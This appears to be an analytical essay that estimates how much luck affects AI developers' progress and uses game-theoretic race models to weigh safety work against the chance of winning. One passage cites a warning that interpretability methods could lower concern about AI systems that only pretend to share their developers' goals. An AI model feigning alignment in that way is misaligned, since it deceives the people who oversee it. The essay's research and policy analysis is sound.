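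Release dates probably explain much of the remainder. Outsiders can see only releases, so capability seems to rise in jumps, and a jump just past a threshold shortens one stage and lengthens the next. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 points in November 2025, and the company did not reach 150 until it released Claude Opus 4.6 more than ten weeks later. If Opus 4.5 had scored 0.03 points higher, Anthropic's second stage would have taken 9.0 months instead of 11.4 and its third 6.5 months instead of 4.1, with no change in the total.

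The effect on the longer interval is much smaller. The seven developers each released a new personal best about every three months. If releases came at exactly regular intervals, a developer would appear to cross a threshold up to three months late, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 months. The errors at the start and finish combine to about 1.2 months in a typical time of 19 months. Removing this error reduces the spread only from 0.15 to 0.14. Real releases are less regular, so this correction is probably too small, but comparisons over short intervals are much less reliable than those over long ones.

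### Lasting differences

Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek took the longest to go from 130 to 142.5 points but were the fastest from 142.5 to 155. A developer with a lasting advantage should be quick in both halves of the interval.

Meta is an extreme case, taking 12.1 months for the lower half and 3.9 for the upper. Part of this reversal comes from the jumps between releases, and copying would also help whichever developer had fallen behind. With so few developers, the reversal could also be a coincidence. Still, these data show no sign that a developer that was fast in 2024 and 2025 was likely to stay fast.

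Computing power is the most obvious source of lasting differences. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, the combined computing power of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was probably equivalent to less than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of a world total of around 16 million. It estimated that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that such estimates have to separate the chips a developer uses from those it owns, since some developers mostly rent theirs. Outsiders can estimate these amounts at least roughly, so any resulting difference in speed belongs with the expected advantages and not in σ.

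Differences in computing power seem to matter less than one might expect. Under the square-root rule that Gan assumes, a developer with twice as much computing power for research is 41% faster, or 0.35 in log speed, which is more than twice the whole measured spread.

Developers have also used very different amounts of computing power to train models with similar scores. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about three points higher with roughly an eighth as many training operations. Four months after Grok 4's release, the Chinese company Moonshot came within about a point of its score with Kimi K2 Thinking, using less than a hundredth as many operations as Grok 4.

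These comparisons leave out the experiments that came before the final training run, and a laggard can save computing power by copying methods that others discovered. The comparisons therefore do not show that computing power is unimportant, but they make it hard to predict a developer's speed from its chips alone, which leaves more room for luck.

### Bad luck at Meta and Google

Some developers have had long periods of slow progress. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was one point behind the best model. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick scored four points more than its predecessor, leaving Meta more than 11 points behind the best model. Epoch's data contain no further Meta model until Muse Spark, a year later, which scored 19.5 points more than Maverick. Meta progressed at about 6 points a year from Llama 3.1-405B to Maverick and 19 points a year from Maverick to Muse Spark.

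Google also slowed down for a while. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 154.6 points in February 2026, close to the best available. For the next six months, Epoch scored only Google's smaller models, and the company's best score rose by just 2.5 points. An outsider can't tell whether a larger model failed, Google chose to work on cheaper models, or it was waiting.

Such spells might reflect bad management or a change of strategy as well as luck, but for σ the cause matters less than whether anyone could have predicted them. Few outside observers in July 2024 would have known that Meta was about to lose most of a year, so for them it counted as luck. Meta's own researchers may have known sooner and should have used a smaller σ for their company.

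### Leads and lags

The table shows how many months after the first developer the others reached each score. These arrival gaps reflect both differences in development speed and any head start.

| Developer | 130 points | 140 points | 150 points | 155 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.8 | First | First | First |
| Anthropic | First | 2.3 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Google | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| xAI | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
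| Meta | 9.5 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Alibaba | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek | 6.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 8.0 |

The second company to reach each of these scores did so 2.3 to 4.1 months after the first. A 5% penalty delays A by about 1.3 months over a two-year race. That is shorter than all four gaps, so the penalty alone would not have changed which company reached any of the scores first.

The gap between two particular companies can change much more than this. Anthropic was nearly three months ahead of OpenAI at 130 points, six months behind at 150, and only a month and a half behind at 160. Some of that swing occurred because Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the threshold, but the swing would have been more than six months even if the model had reached it.

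The lead also changes often. GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. With a 5% penalty, A loses 2.6 weeks of progress a year, so it would take almost three years to fall seven weeks behind.

This comparison overstates how often the lead moves between developers, because a company often replaces its own leading model. In Epoch's data from September 2026, a different developer took the lead in only nine of the 17 changes, and OpenAI led for about 80% of the period between February 2024 and June 2026. Many of the margins were also too small to be statistically meaningful. The rankings also differ between editions of the data, with Claude Fable 5 just behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the earlier edition and just ahead of it in the later one. Artificial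 Analysis (2026), which keeps a separate index of AI models, ranked OpenAI second in November with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The lag between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models is another measure of how far followers trail. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index instead and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a model OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier.

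The lag is longer on some specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A developer's position in a race therefore depends on which capability decides the winner, and an average over many tests may hide a large lead in that capability. Even a lag of four months is about three times the delay that a 5% penalty causes over two years.

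The gap between the United States and China has been more stable. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The first Chinese model to reach 130 points came 6.2 months after the first American one, and the first to reach 155 came 7.1 months after. The leading American models took 17.7 months to go from 130 to 155, and the leading Chinese models took 18.6.

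The σ implied by those two times is only 0.04. A single comparison can't establish such a low number, but there is good reason to expect countries to be more predictable than companies, because a country's position depends on whichever of its companies is doing best. When DeepSeek slowed in early 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba moved ahead of it, so China's best score kept rising. Someone who defines A and B as countries should probably use a smaller σ than someone who defines them as companies, and should also allow for a sizeable American head start.

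### Biases in the estimate

Several biases make luck look less important than it is. One is that the first table includes only the seven developers that made it from 130 to 155 points and leaves out those that got stuck. Mistral first passed 130 points in May 2025 with a score of 135.3, and by April 2026 it had reached 142.5. At that pace, it would take about 32 months to get from its first score above 130 to 155. Adding Mistral with this projected time raises the spread from 0.15 to 0.24, though some of its slowness may have been predictable from its resources, so not all of the increase should count toward σ. Microsoft passed 130 points in December 2024 with Phi-4, and the data contain no later Microsoft model.

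Failed models have the same effect inside a company. If a training run goes badly, the company may never release the result, and outsiders see only a longer wait. That wait counts toward the measured time only if the company eventually succeeds.

Copying also hides some of the effect of luck, because it brings a slow developer's finishing time closer to its rivals'. The measured spread therefore includes only the luck that remains after copying. That spread is right for a race in which copying continues to the end, but too small for one in which the leaders become more secretive.

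Release decisions can make the estimate too high or too low. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, almost four months after announcing it, although the two versions may have differed. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If that model would already have scored above 155 points in February, Anthropic's time in the first table should be about 20 months instead of 21.8. The relevant date is when a company first had such a model, but outsiders rarely know it.

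Index points are also an imperfect measure of work. Going from 150 to 155 points may take more research than going from 130 to 135, and a developer that concentrates on abilities the index barely covers will look slow. The developers also started at different times, which adds another error. Anthropic passed 130 points in June 2024, when the best scores of non-reasoning models were rising by only about 6 points a year, while Meta started in April 2025, after reasoning models had arrived. Some of the difference between their times therefore reflects shared luck that did not fully cancel out.

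Finally, part of the measured spread was predictable. An observer in 2024 might have expected OpenAI to be quick because it was already developing reasoning models. Removing the part that informed observers expected would lower σ, but nobody seems to have recorded such expectations for all seven companies in advance.

### A plausible range for σ

For two companies facing about two years of broadly familiar work, a σ of 0.1 to 0.3 is defensible. The direct measurements of 0.11 to 0.15 are near the bottom of this range, but the missing failures and the effects of copying suggest the true value is somewhat higher, and 0.2 is a reasonable middle value.

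The upper limit is easier to defend than the lower one. If σ were 0.5, the slower developer in a typical pair would take about 1.76 times as long as the faster one, but the largest ratio between any two of the seven developers is 1.5. At the lower end, release dates and predictable differences could account for much of a spread of 0.11, so a σ below 0.1 is possible for two rivals that know each other unusually well.

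The range would not apply to a capability that required a new approach. The measurements come from a period when every leading developer improved language models in similar ways and could watch the others do it. If progress depended on an idea nobody had yet thought of, the past spread in index scores would be little help in predicting the next race, and values of 0.5 or more would be plausible.

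From an even start, a developer that does little more than test its finished models, with a δ of 1% or less, reduces its chance of winning by at most about three percentage points anywhere in the range of σ. A 5% penalty reduces it by 5 to 14 points, and by about 10 at the measured σ of 0.15. A 10% penalty reduces it by 10 to 27 points, and by 19 at the measured σ, so a more precise estimate of σ would be very useful to anyone deciding whether to accept a penalty of that size.

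But rivals rarely start level, and the observed gaps between them affect the chance of winning more than a 5% penalty does. Suppose A is four months behind, about as far as Anthropic was behind OpenAI at 155 points, so A has 28 months of work left and B has 24. With σ = 0.2, A's chance of winning is 29% without a penalty and 23% with a 5% penalty. If A were four months ahead instead, the same penalty would lower its chance from 71% to 64%.

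## When a safer system is worth a lower chance of winning

Safety work lowers A's chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster less likely if A wins. Whether the work is worthwhile depends on how safe each developer's system would be and how much A's leaders would mind losing to a rival whose system turned out to be safe. We assume at first that B's speed and safety stay the same whatever A does.

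### The break-even rule

Give A's own safe win a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0, whoever causes it. A safe win by B is worth v to A, usually somewhere between the two. If p is A's win probability, and s_A and s_B are the chances that each developer's system would be safe, then

expected value = p × s_A + (1 − p) × s_B × v

Suppose A and B are evenly matched, each system is 80% likely to be safe, and A thinks a safe win by B is half as good as a safe win of its own. A's expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6.

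*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives a rule from this formula. If A moves a few researchers from safety to capabilities, its win probability rises by a small amount Δp and its safety falls by Δs. In the extra races A wins, it gets s_A instead of v × s_B. In the races it would have won anyway, it loses Δs. The move therefore pays if

Δp × (s_A − v × s_B) > p × Δs

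Dividing both sides by p × s_A and rearranging gives the essay's version:

(Δs / s_A) / (Δp / p) < 1 − (v × s_B) / s_A

The left side is the proportional loss of safety divided by the proportional gain in win probability. The right side is the share of the value that A loses when B wins instead, which is one half in the example. So if a cut raises A's win probability by 1%, from 50% to 50.5%, it is worth making only if it lowers A's safety by less than 0.5%, which means safety that starts at 80% must stay above 79.6%.

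A whole safety programme is too big a change for this rule, but the same reasoning gives an exact answer. The programme pays if it raises A's safety by more than

(win probability lost / win probability left) × (s_A − v × s_B)

where s_A is A's safety without the programme.

Armstrong and colleagues weigh a better chance of winning against added risk in the same way. They call 1 − v "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

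The rule also applies to a developer with no rival. In this case, "losing" means failing to build the system by some date. Losing is perfectly safe because life goes on as before, and v is the value of carrying on without the system. Someone who expects the world to handle AI more wisely later might put v above 1, and should then do only safety research.

### Why a race without luck rewards cutting safety

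In a race without luck, a developer that is just behind can win by cutting a little safety. Suppose that both developers do some safety work and B is 0.1% faster. The expected-value formula gives A an expected value of 0.4, which comes entirely from the chance that B's system is safe. If A can overtake B by giving up 0.1 percentage points of safety, A's expected value rises to 0.799.

A is still tempted to cut safety work when the cut it needs is small. If B's lead were a tenth as large, A could overtake it with about a tenth of the cut and would gain just as much. The essay's first model treats every loss as equally bad, but the jump in A's payoff from overtaking B doesn't depend on that assumption. It remains whenever A prefers its own win by some definite amount, and a small enough cut always sacrifices less than that amount. In practice, nobody can move a millionth of a researcher's effort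 from safety to capabilities, but A only needs a cut that sacrifices little compared with what it gains by winning.

A would make very large cuts too. It would rather win with a system that is 41% likely to be safe than lose to one that is 80% likely to be, since 0.41 is more than half of 0.8. Once A is ahead, it has no reason to cut further, but B is then tempted to do the same.

When luck affects the race, A's win probability rises gradually with its speed instead of jumping. At σ = 0.2, working 0.1% faster raises that probability by about 0.14 percentage points in an even race. This adds 0.00056 to A's expected value, while the lost safety subtracts 0.0005, so cutting safety work is barely worthwhile. At σ = 0.5, the gain is only 0.00023, which is less than the loss, so A should not cut its safety work.

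### A 5% penalty in the running example

The lognormal formula gives the win probability A loses, and therefore the safety A needs in return. The table shows the safety level at which A breaks even, assuming that the developers start level, both systems would be 80% likely to be safe without A's extra work, and v is 0.5.

| σ | δ = 1% | δ = 5% | δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.4% | 95.8% | Impossible |
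| 0.2 | 81.2% | 86.7% | 96.4% |
| 0.3 | 80.8% | 84.3% | 89.8% |
| 0.5 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 85.4% |

At σ = 0.5, a 5% penalty is worth accepting if the safety work reduces the risk of disaster from 20% to 17.5%, or by about an eighth. At σ = 0.1, the work has to eliminate about four-fifths of the risk to justify the same penalty. In the top right-hand corner, A's chance of winning falls so far that even a perfectly safe system would not make up for it.

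A head start makes safety work easier to justify. With δ = 5% and σ = 0.2, A breaks even at about 84% if it is four months ahead (24 months of work against B's 28) and at about 90% if it is four months behind. The penalty lowers A's chance of winning by a similar number of percentage points in both cases, but A wins more often when it is ahead, so it benefits from its safer system more often.

### How bad it would be for the rival to win

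The value of B's victory matters as much as the odds of winning. The next table keeps δ at 5% and A's starting safety at 80%, and varies B's safety and how much A values a safe win by B.

| Value of B's safe win (v) | B's safety | Break-even, σ = 0.1 | Break-even, σ = 0.2 | Break-even, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 74.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| 1 | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 40% | 95.8% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
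| 0.5 | 80% | 95.8% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | Impossible | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| 0 | Any | Impossible | 93.4% | 84.9% |

If A doesn't mind who wins and both systems are equally safe, any improvement in safety justifies the slowdown. If B is much more careful than A, A benefits from slowing down even if its own system becomes no safer, because B wins more often. This requires v × s_B to be greater than s_A, so A may not benefit if it strongly dislikes losing to B, even when B is more careful.

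Losing to a reckless rival is more dangerous, so A's safety work must add more safety to justify the same drop in A's chance of winning. The rival's effect on this decision depends only on the product of v, the value to A of a safe win by the rival, and s_B, the chance that the rival's system is safe. For example, a rival with a 40% chance of a safe system, whose safe win A would be happy to see, has the same effect as a rival with an 80% chance whose safe win is worth half as much to A.

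The size of v also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose A's leaders give their own safe win 100 points, a safe win by B 50 and a disaster 0, so that v is 0.5. If they lower the score for a disaster to −900, a safe win by B is 95% of the way from disaster to their own safe win, so v becomes 0.95. At σ = 0.2, the break-even point falls from 86.7% to 80.7%. People who think AI could cause human extinction should therefore often care less about who wins than their political loyalties suggest.

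Writers disagree about v and s_B in a race between the United States and China. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* predicts that most people would live fairly well if the Chinese Communist Party controlled the most advanced AI, but that moral progress would stall and most of the future's potential value would be lost. It also predicts that a Chinese lead would make AI less safe, partly because fewer people in China understand the risk of losing control of AI, and partly because the lead would probably be narrow, so both countries would race recklessly.

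*China won't win the AI race* suggests that the party's determination to stay in power could make it quicker to stop an AI system that threatened its control. The essay argues that China will accept slower AI development, citing the country's refusal of some advanced American chips and court rulings that protect workers whose jobs AI has taken. But it concedes that officials under pressure might hide problems. Both essays are informal and neither estimates v, so A's leaders should at least check whether their decision changes between, say, v = 0.3 and v = 0.9.

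The value of v may be higher between two companies in the same country, at least for the public. It can be lower for a company's owners, because they lose money when a rival wins. In Gan's model of three racing companies, one month of delay lowers a company's expected payoff by about 2.75%, nearly all of it because the company is less likely to win the commercial prize. The company will therefore accept the delay only if it raises everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least the same proportion. If all three companies slowed down together, the loss would be only 0.25%, because none would fall behind the others.

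Rivals can also change v. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. In the running example with σ = 0.2, raising v from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers A's break-even point from 86.7% to 81.3%.

### Copying a reckless rival

The 2018 essay also considers a rival that is likely to finish first with an unsafe system. A commenter corrected a mistake in the original calculation, and the author accepted the correction.

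Suppose that A has a 10% chance of winning and an 80% chance of building a safe system, while B's system has a 40% chance of being safe. A can gradually adopt B's policy. If A copies B completely, its chance of winning rises to 50% and its chance of building a safe system falls to 40%. The example assumes that both chances change linearly as A moves toward B's policy, and that A doesn't care who wins as long as the system is safe (v = 1).

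A improves the overall chance of a safe outcome only when it wins with a system safer than B's. The improvement is A's chance of winning, p, multiplied by its safety advantage over B. That advantage shrinks in proportion to (0.5 − p) and disappears when A has copied B completely. The improvement is therefore proportional to p × (0.5 − p), which is largest at p = 25%, so A should cut safety only while its chance of winning is below 25%. In this case, A would stop at 65% safety, raising the chance of a safe outcome from 44% to about 46%. Copying B completely would lower it to 40%.

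The 25% threshold depends on v but not on how reckless B is. If A thinks a safe win by B is only half as good as its own, it should keep cutting safety work until it has a 35% chance of winning and 55% safety. The example also uses straight lines only for convenience. Still, it shows that a reckless rival justifies some cuts mainly when A would otherwise be very likely to lose. In a lognormal race with σ = 0.2 and no head start, A's chance falls to 25% only when it works about 17% more slowly than B.

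### Safety gains are harder to measure than speed losses

One objection is that A's leaders can estimate how much time safety work takes but can't say whether it makes a system 82% or 96% likely to be safe. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In the paper's main scenario, a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a fixed limit without delaying development by more than a year. No policy can achieve both unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

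Uncertainty alone doesn't make safety work fail the rule. Expected value rises in direct proportion to s_A, so only the average improvement matters. A programme with an even chance of adding 14 percentage points of safety or nothing counts as adding seven, just above the 6.7 that A needs at σ = 0.2.

The loss in win probability is also uncertain. Even if A knows that δ is 5%, the safety gain it needs ranges from 4.3 points at σ = 0.3 to 15.8 points at σ = 0.1, and both values of σ are defensible for today's companies. A developer is inconsistent if it demands precise evidence of the safety gain but treats the loss in win probability as known.

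The average gain could still be small. In Gan's model, slowing down helps racing companies only because safety research continues in the meantime. If they learned nothing from that research, slowing down would make things worse, because they would be exposed for longer to the dangers of the systems they already had.

Slowing down can also give A more time to use each generation of AI systems for safety research, a benefit not counted in its safety budget. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to do this before the next generation replaces the current one. A 5% slowdown gives A about 5% more time with each generation. The benefit is modest and depends on A using the time well.

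The practical difficulty is probably bias. Managers who rely on what they can see will tend to undervalue safety work, because they notice a missed deadline within weeks but never see a disaster that the work prevented. Safety teams, however, have their own reasons to overstate its value.

### Cheaper safety can encourage more risk

Drivers may go faster in a safer car, which cancels some of the benefit. Economists call this risk compensation, and the break-even rule shows why it might happen in an AI race. The safer A's system is, the more A gains by winning, so the more safety A will trade for speed.

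Suppose that A's safety programme slows it down by 5% and raises the chance that its system is safe from 80% to 87%. At σ = 0.2 and v = 0.5, the programme is just worthwhile, because it adds seven points and needs to add only 6.7 to make up for the lost speed. A new method then adds three points of safety without slowing A down. A's safety is now 83% without the programme, and the programme has to add 7.2 points to be worthwhile. It still adds only seven, so A drops it and ends up with a system that is 83% likely to be safe, down from 87% before the new method.

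This reversal happens only because the programme was barely worth doing in the first place. If the new method had added ten points, A would still have dropped the programme, but A's safety would have risen from 87% to 90%. The chance of a safe outcome, whoever wins, would have risen from 83% to 85%, compared with 87.3% if A had kept the programme.

In Gan's simulations, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies did not speed up. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tested, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured risk compensation among AI developers.

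*Representation Engineering* (2023), which introduces methods for reading and steering what happens inside a model, warns that such work could make people less worried about AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Developers or countries might then race harder. If the methods work less well than they think, the extra speed brings more risk than they intended to take.

Risk compensation occurs only if a developer is holding back. If B already works as fast as it can and would release its system regardless, making that system safer is simply an improvement. The effect should be stronger for developers that pause or delay releases when they are worried. OpenAI resumed training in October 2026 after improving its security, so better safeguards can lead to faster development even when everyone behaves sensibly. To limit the effect, a developer could set a minimum level of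 safety testing in advance and keep to it when new methods make its systems safer.

### The rival may react

All these calculations assume that B does not respond to A's slowdown. If it does, both A's chance of winning and the safety of B's system can change.

With δ = 5%, σ = 0.2 and v = 0.5, A needs its system to be 86.7% likely to be safe to break even. If B feels less pressure and slows down by 2%, raising its safety from 80% to 81%, A's break-even point falls to 83.2%. If B instead sees a chance to pull away, speeds up by 2% and lets its safety drop to 75%, A's break-even point rises to 93.6%. A fairly small reaction by B can therefore decide whether A's safety work is worthwhile.

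In Gan's model, B's reaction depends on how much of the reward goes to the winner. When one of three equal companies slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the commercial prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, and speed up if it is small. With only two companies, Gan's condition for the other company to slow down too holds for a prize of any size. The reaction may still be modest, since when one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the others cut that research's share of their computing power only from 50% to 35%.

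## Models in which both developers choose their safety effort once

Each developer's best choice of safety effort depends on the other's. Economists usually analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

Suppose each developer can be careful or fast. Being careful reduces its speed by 5% and raises the chance that its system is safe from 80% to 84%. As before, σ is 0.2, and each developer values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own. The table shows A's expected value, and B's is the mirror image.

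| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.630 | 0.588 |
| **A is fast** | 0.637 | 0.600 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by being fast, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to be fast. Each then gets 0.600, less than the 0.630 each would get if both were careful.

More luck can remove the dilemma. At σ = 0.5, A does better by being careful, whatever B does. A gets 0.607 instead of 0.600 if B is fast, and 0.630 instead of 0.621 if B is careful.

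Developers in published models can choose from a range of safety levels. In the models below, each developer chooses once and keeps that level throughout the race.

### When the highest score always wins

Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which equals the chance that its system would be safe. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. On the scale used earlier, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is enmity.

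The parameter µ determines how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. At µ = 2, the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether.

If two teams have µ = 2 and e = 1, each regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster, and their safety levels depend on what they know.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by only half a percentage point, because the two capabilities are seldom close enough for the cut to change the winner. The extra wins would add 0.005 to the team's expected payoff, but having 0.01 less safety in the half of races it would have won anyway would subtract 0.005, so the team would gain nothing.

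If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk. A team with a capability of 0.5 wins only when its rival is weaker, which happens a quarter of the time. It therefore loses little by making its wins more dangerous, and chooses a safety level of 0.25. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. The overall chance of disaster is 33%.

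If both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Say A has a capability of 1.3 and B has 1.0. B gets nothing from losing, so it would abandon safety entirely for a chance of winning, and its score would then be 1.0. A has to score at least that much, so its safety level can be at most 0.3, and it wins with a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, A could have been completely safe and still won. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42%.

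The table gives the chance of disaster for other values of µ and e, calculated from the same formulas.

| µ | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When µ is large, public knowledge is the most dangerous case. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. If they also know each other's, the winner is dangerous whenever their capabilities are close, which is much more common. This order can reverse when capability matters little and enmity is moderate, as in the last row.

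Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. When µ = 2, e = 1 and nobody knows any capabilities, the chance is 0% with two teams and 60% with five. Each of the five teams wins only one race in five, so it has less to lose by making its system riskier. But adding teams lowers the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is very large. At µ = 10, the chance is 1.3% with two teams and about 0.5% with five, because one of the five is very likely to be strong.

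The column in which teams know no capabilities describes a race with luck, because a difference in capability that nobody can predict has the same effect as unpredictable speed, with µ in place of σ. Doubling µ halves the number of close races and doubles the safety level each team chooses, up to a maximum of 1. So even in this model, luck leads teams to choose more safety, as long as they choose before finding out who was lucky.

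The model's main weakness is its winning rule. Once capabilities are public, a slight increase in safety effort can turn a certain win into a certain loss, as in a race without luck. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In 2013 they thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about any team's capabilities, because nobody could say how hard the problem was. Today's developers know more because they can compare each other's released models on public tests, but they probably don't know how good their rivals' unreleased systems are.

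### Adding luck to the result

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up but makes the result partly random. It uses a logit contest function, in which m sets how decisive a lead in score is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and an 88% chance at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

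The paper finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives the details.

Two developers that know they are equally capable are the easiest case to work out. If one of them lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its win probability rises by m/4 times that amount. Each extra win is worth e × s more than a safe win by the rival, where s is the safety level both have chosen. The cost is the extra risk in the half of races it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

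(m/4) × e × s = 1/2, so s = 2 / (m × e)

If this is greater than 1, both developers choose full safety. With e = 0.9, they do so whenever m is below about 2.2.

In the draft's version of the model, the loser can also cause harm. Overall safety is therefore a weighted average of the two developers' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's. The last column of the table shows what equally capable developers choose when both levels have equal weight (γ = 0.5).

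| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level if only the winner matters | Safety level if both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 100% | 61% |
| 5 | 62% | 44% | 24% |
| 10 | 73% | 22% | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% | 6% |

When the loser's choices also affect overall safety, safety falls because each developer bears only part of the consequences of its own choice. Unequal capability adds to the problem because the loser is usually the less capable developer, which tends to have cut more corners.

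Luck also changes how dangerous it is for developers to know each other's capabilities. Some learn that they are close in capability and cut safety to win. Others learn that they are far apart, and in a race with plenty of luck they become much safer, because cutting corners would barely change the odds. Developers that know only their own capabilities never learn that they are far apart. In the draft's main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. Knowing no capabilities at all is not the more dangerous case at any m.

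If the score stands for the logarithm of speed, m = 6 corresponds to a σ of about 0.19, which is close to the middle of the plausible range for today's companies. But moving from no safety to full safety lowers the score by 1, which would reduce a developer's speed by 63%. Safety work in 2026 probably slowed developers much less. At the same σ, two equally capable developers would choose full safety if it reduced their speed by less than about 31%. The model is therefore better evidence that luck matters than that any particular threshold is correct.

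According to the draft, the model also assumes that developers know exactly how much risk their safety work removes, and that each unit of safety requires the same sacrifice. In reality the first precautions may require little sacrifice and the last ones a great deal, and developers could then keep the easy ones even in a decisive race.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026), models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. It finds that when the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

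A much simpler model shows why this can happen. Let the developers search for a single breakthrough, so that each one's win probability is its share of their combined speed. Each puts a share x of its resources into speed, and the remaining share, 1 − x, is the chance that its system is safe. With two developers, A's expected value is

[ x_A(1 − x_A) + v × x_B(1 − x_B) ] / (x_A + x_B)

where v is again the value of a rival's safe win. With v = 0.5, each developer spends 20% of its resources on speed in equilibrium, and its system is 80% likely to be safe. With three developers, the share spent on speed rises to 25%, and with five it rises to 29%. A developer with more rivals wins less often, so it loses less by making its system riskier.

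The simple model also shows why a developer can gain by promising to be careful. If A cuts its speed share from 20% to 10% and B doesn't react, A's expected value falls from 0.60 to 0.57. But A is now less likely to win, and its system would be safer if it did, so B does best by cutting its own speed share to about 15.5%. A's expected value then rises to 0.61 and B's to 0.69, and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 80% to 87%.

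A has to make the promise believable, though. Once B has slowed down, A would do best by raising its speed share again to about 18%, and B knows this. The Nash equilibrium is therefore still 20% each unless something binds A to its promise, such as a law, a contract, or an outside monitor with enforcement powers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's three economists work, describes the result as a safer race that can leave every firm better off. This conflicts with the common fear that rivals will take advantage of a careful developer. The result depends on rivals caring about catastrophe and believing the careful developer's promise, so a company that doubts there is any danger would have less reason to slow down.

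The paper also identifies a critical number of firms above which they expect to lose, rather than benefit, from achieving AGI, because competition has made the technology so dangerous. Each firm still prefers to race and hope to win, because staying out would not protect it from a catastrophe caused by a rival. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita think this may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while continuing to invest billions in it. Other explanations also fit, such as a sincere belief that a rival would be less careful.

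Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in the model, but they reduce the risk of catastrophe only when there are fewer firms than the critical number. A firm with few rivals can use some of the extra resources for safety. This complicates proposals to make AI safer by restricting chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the price of computing power in a related model. If developers are identical, a higher price promotes safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

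The result about more firms depends on the assumption that the firms divide a fixed pool of resources. This is reasonable for scarce chips in the short run, but a new firm may bring in new investors and lead chipmakers to expand production.

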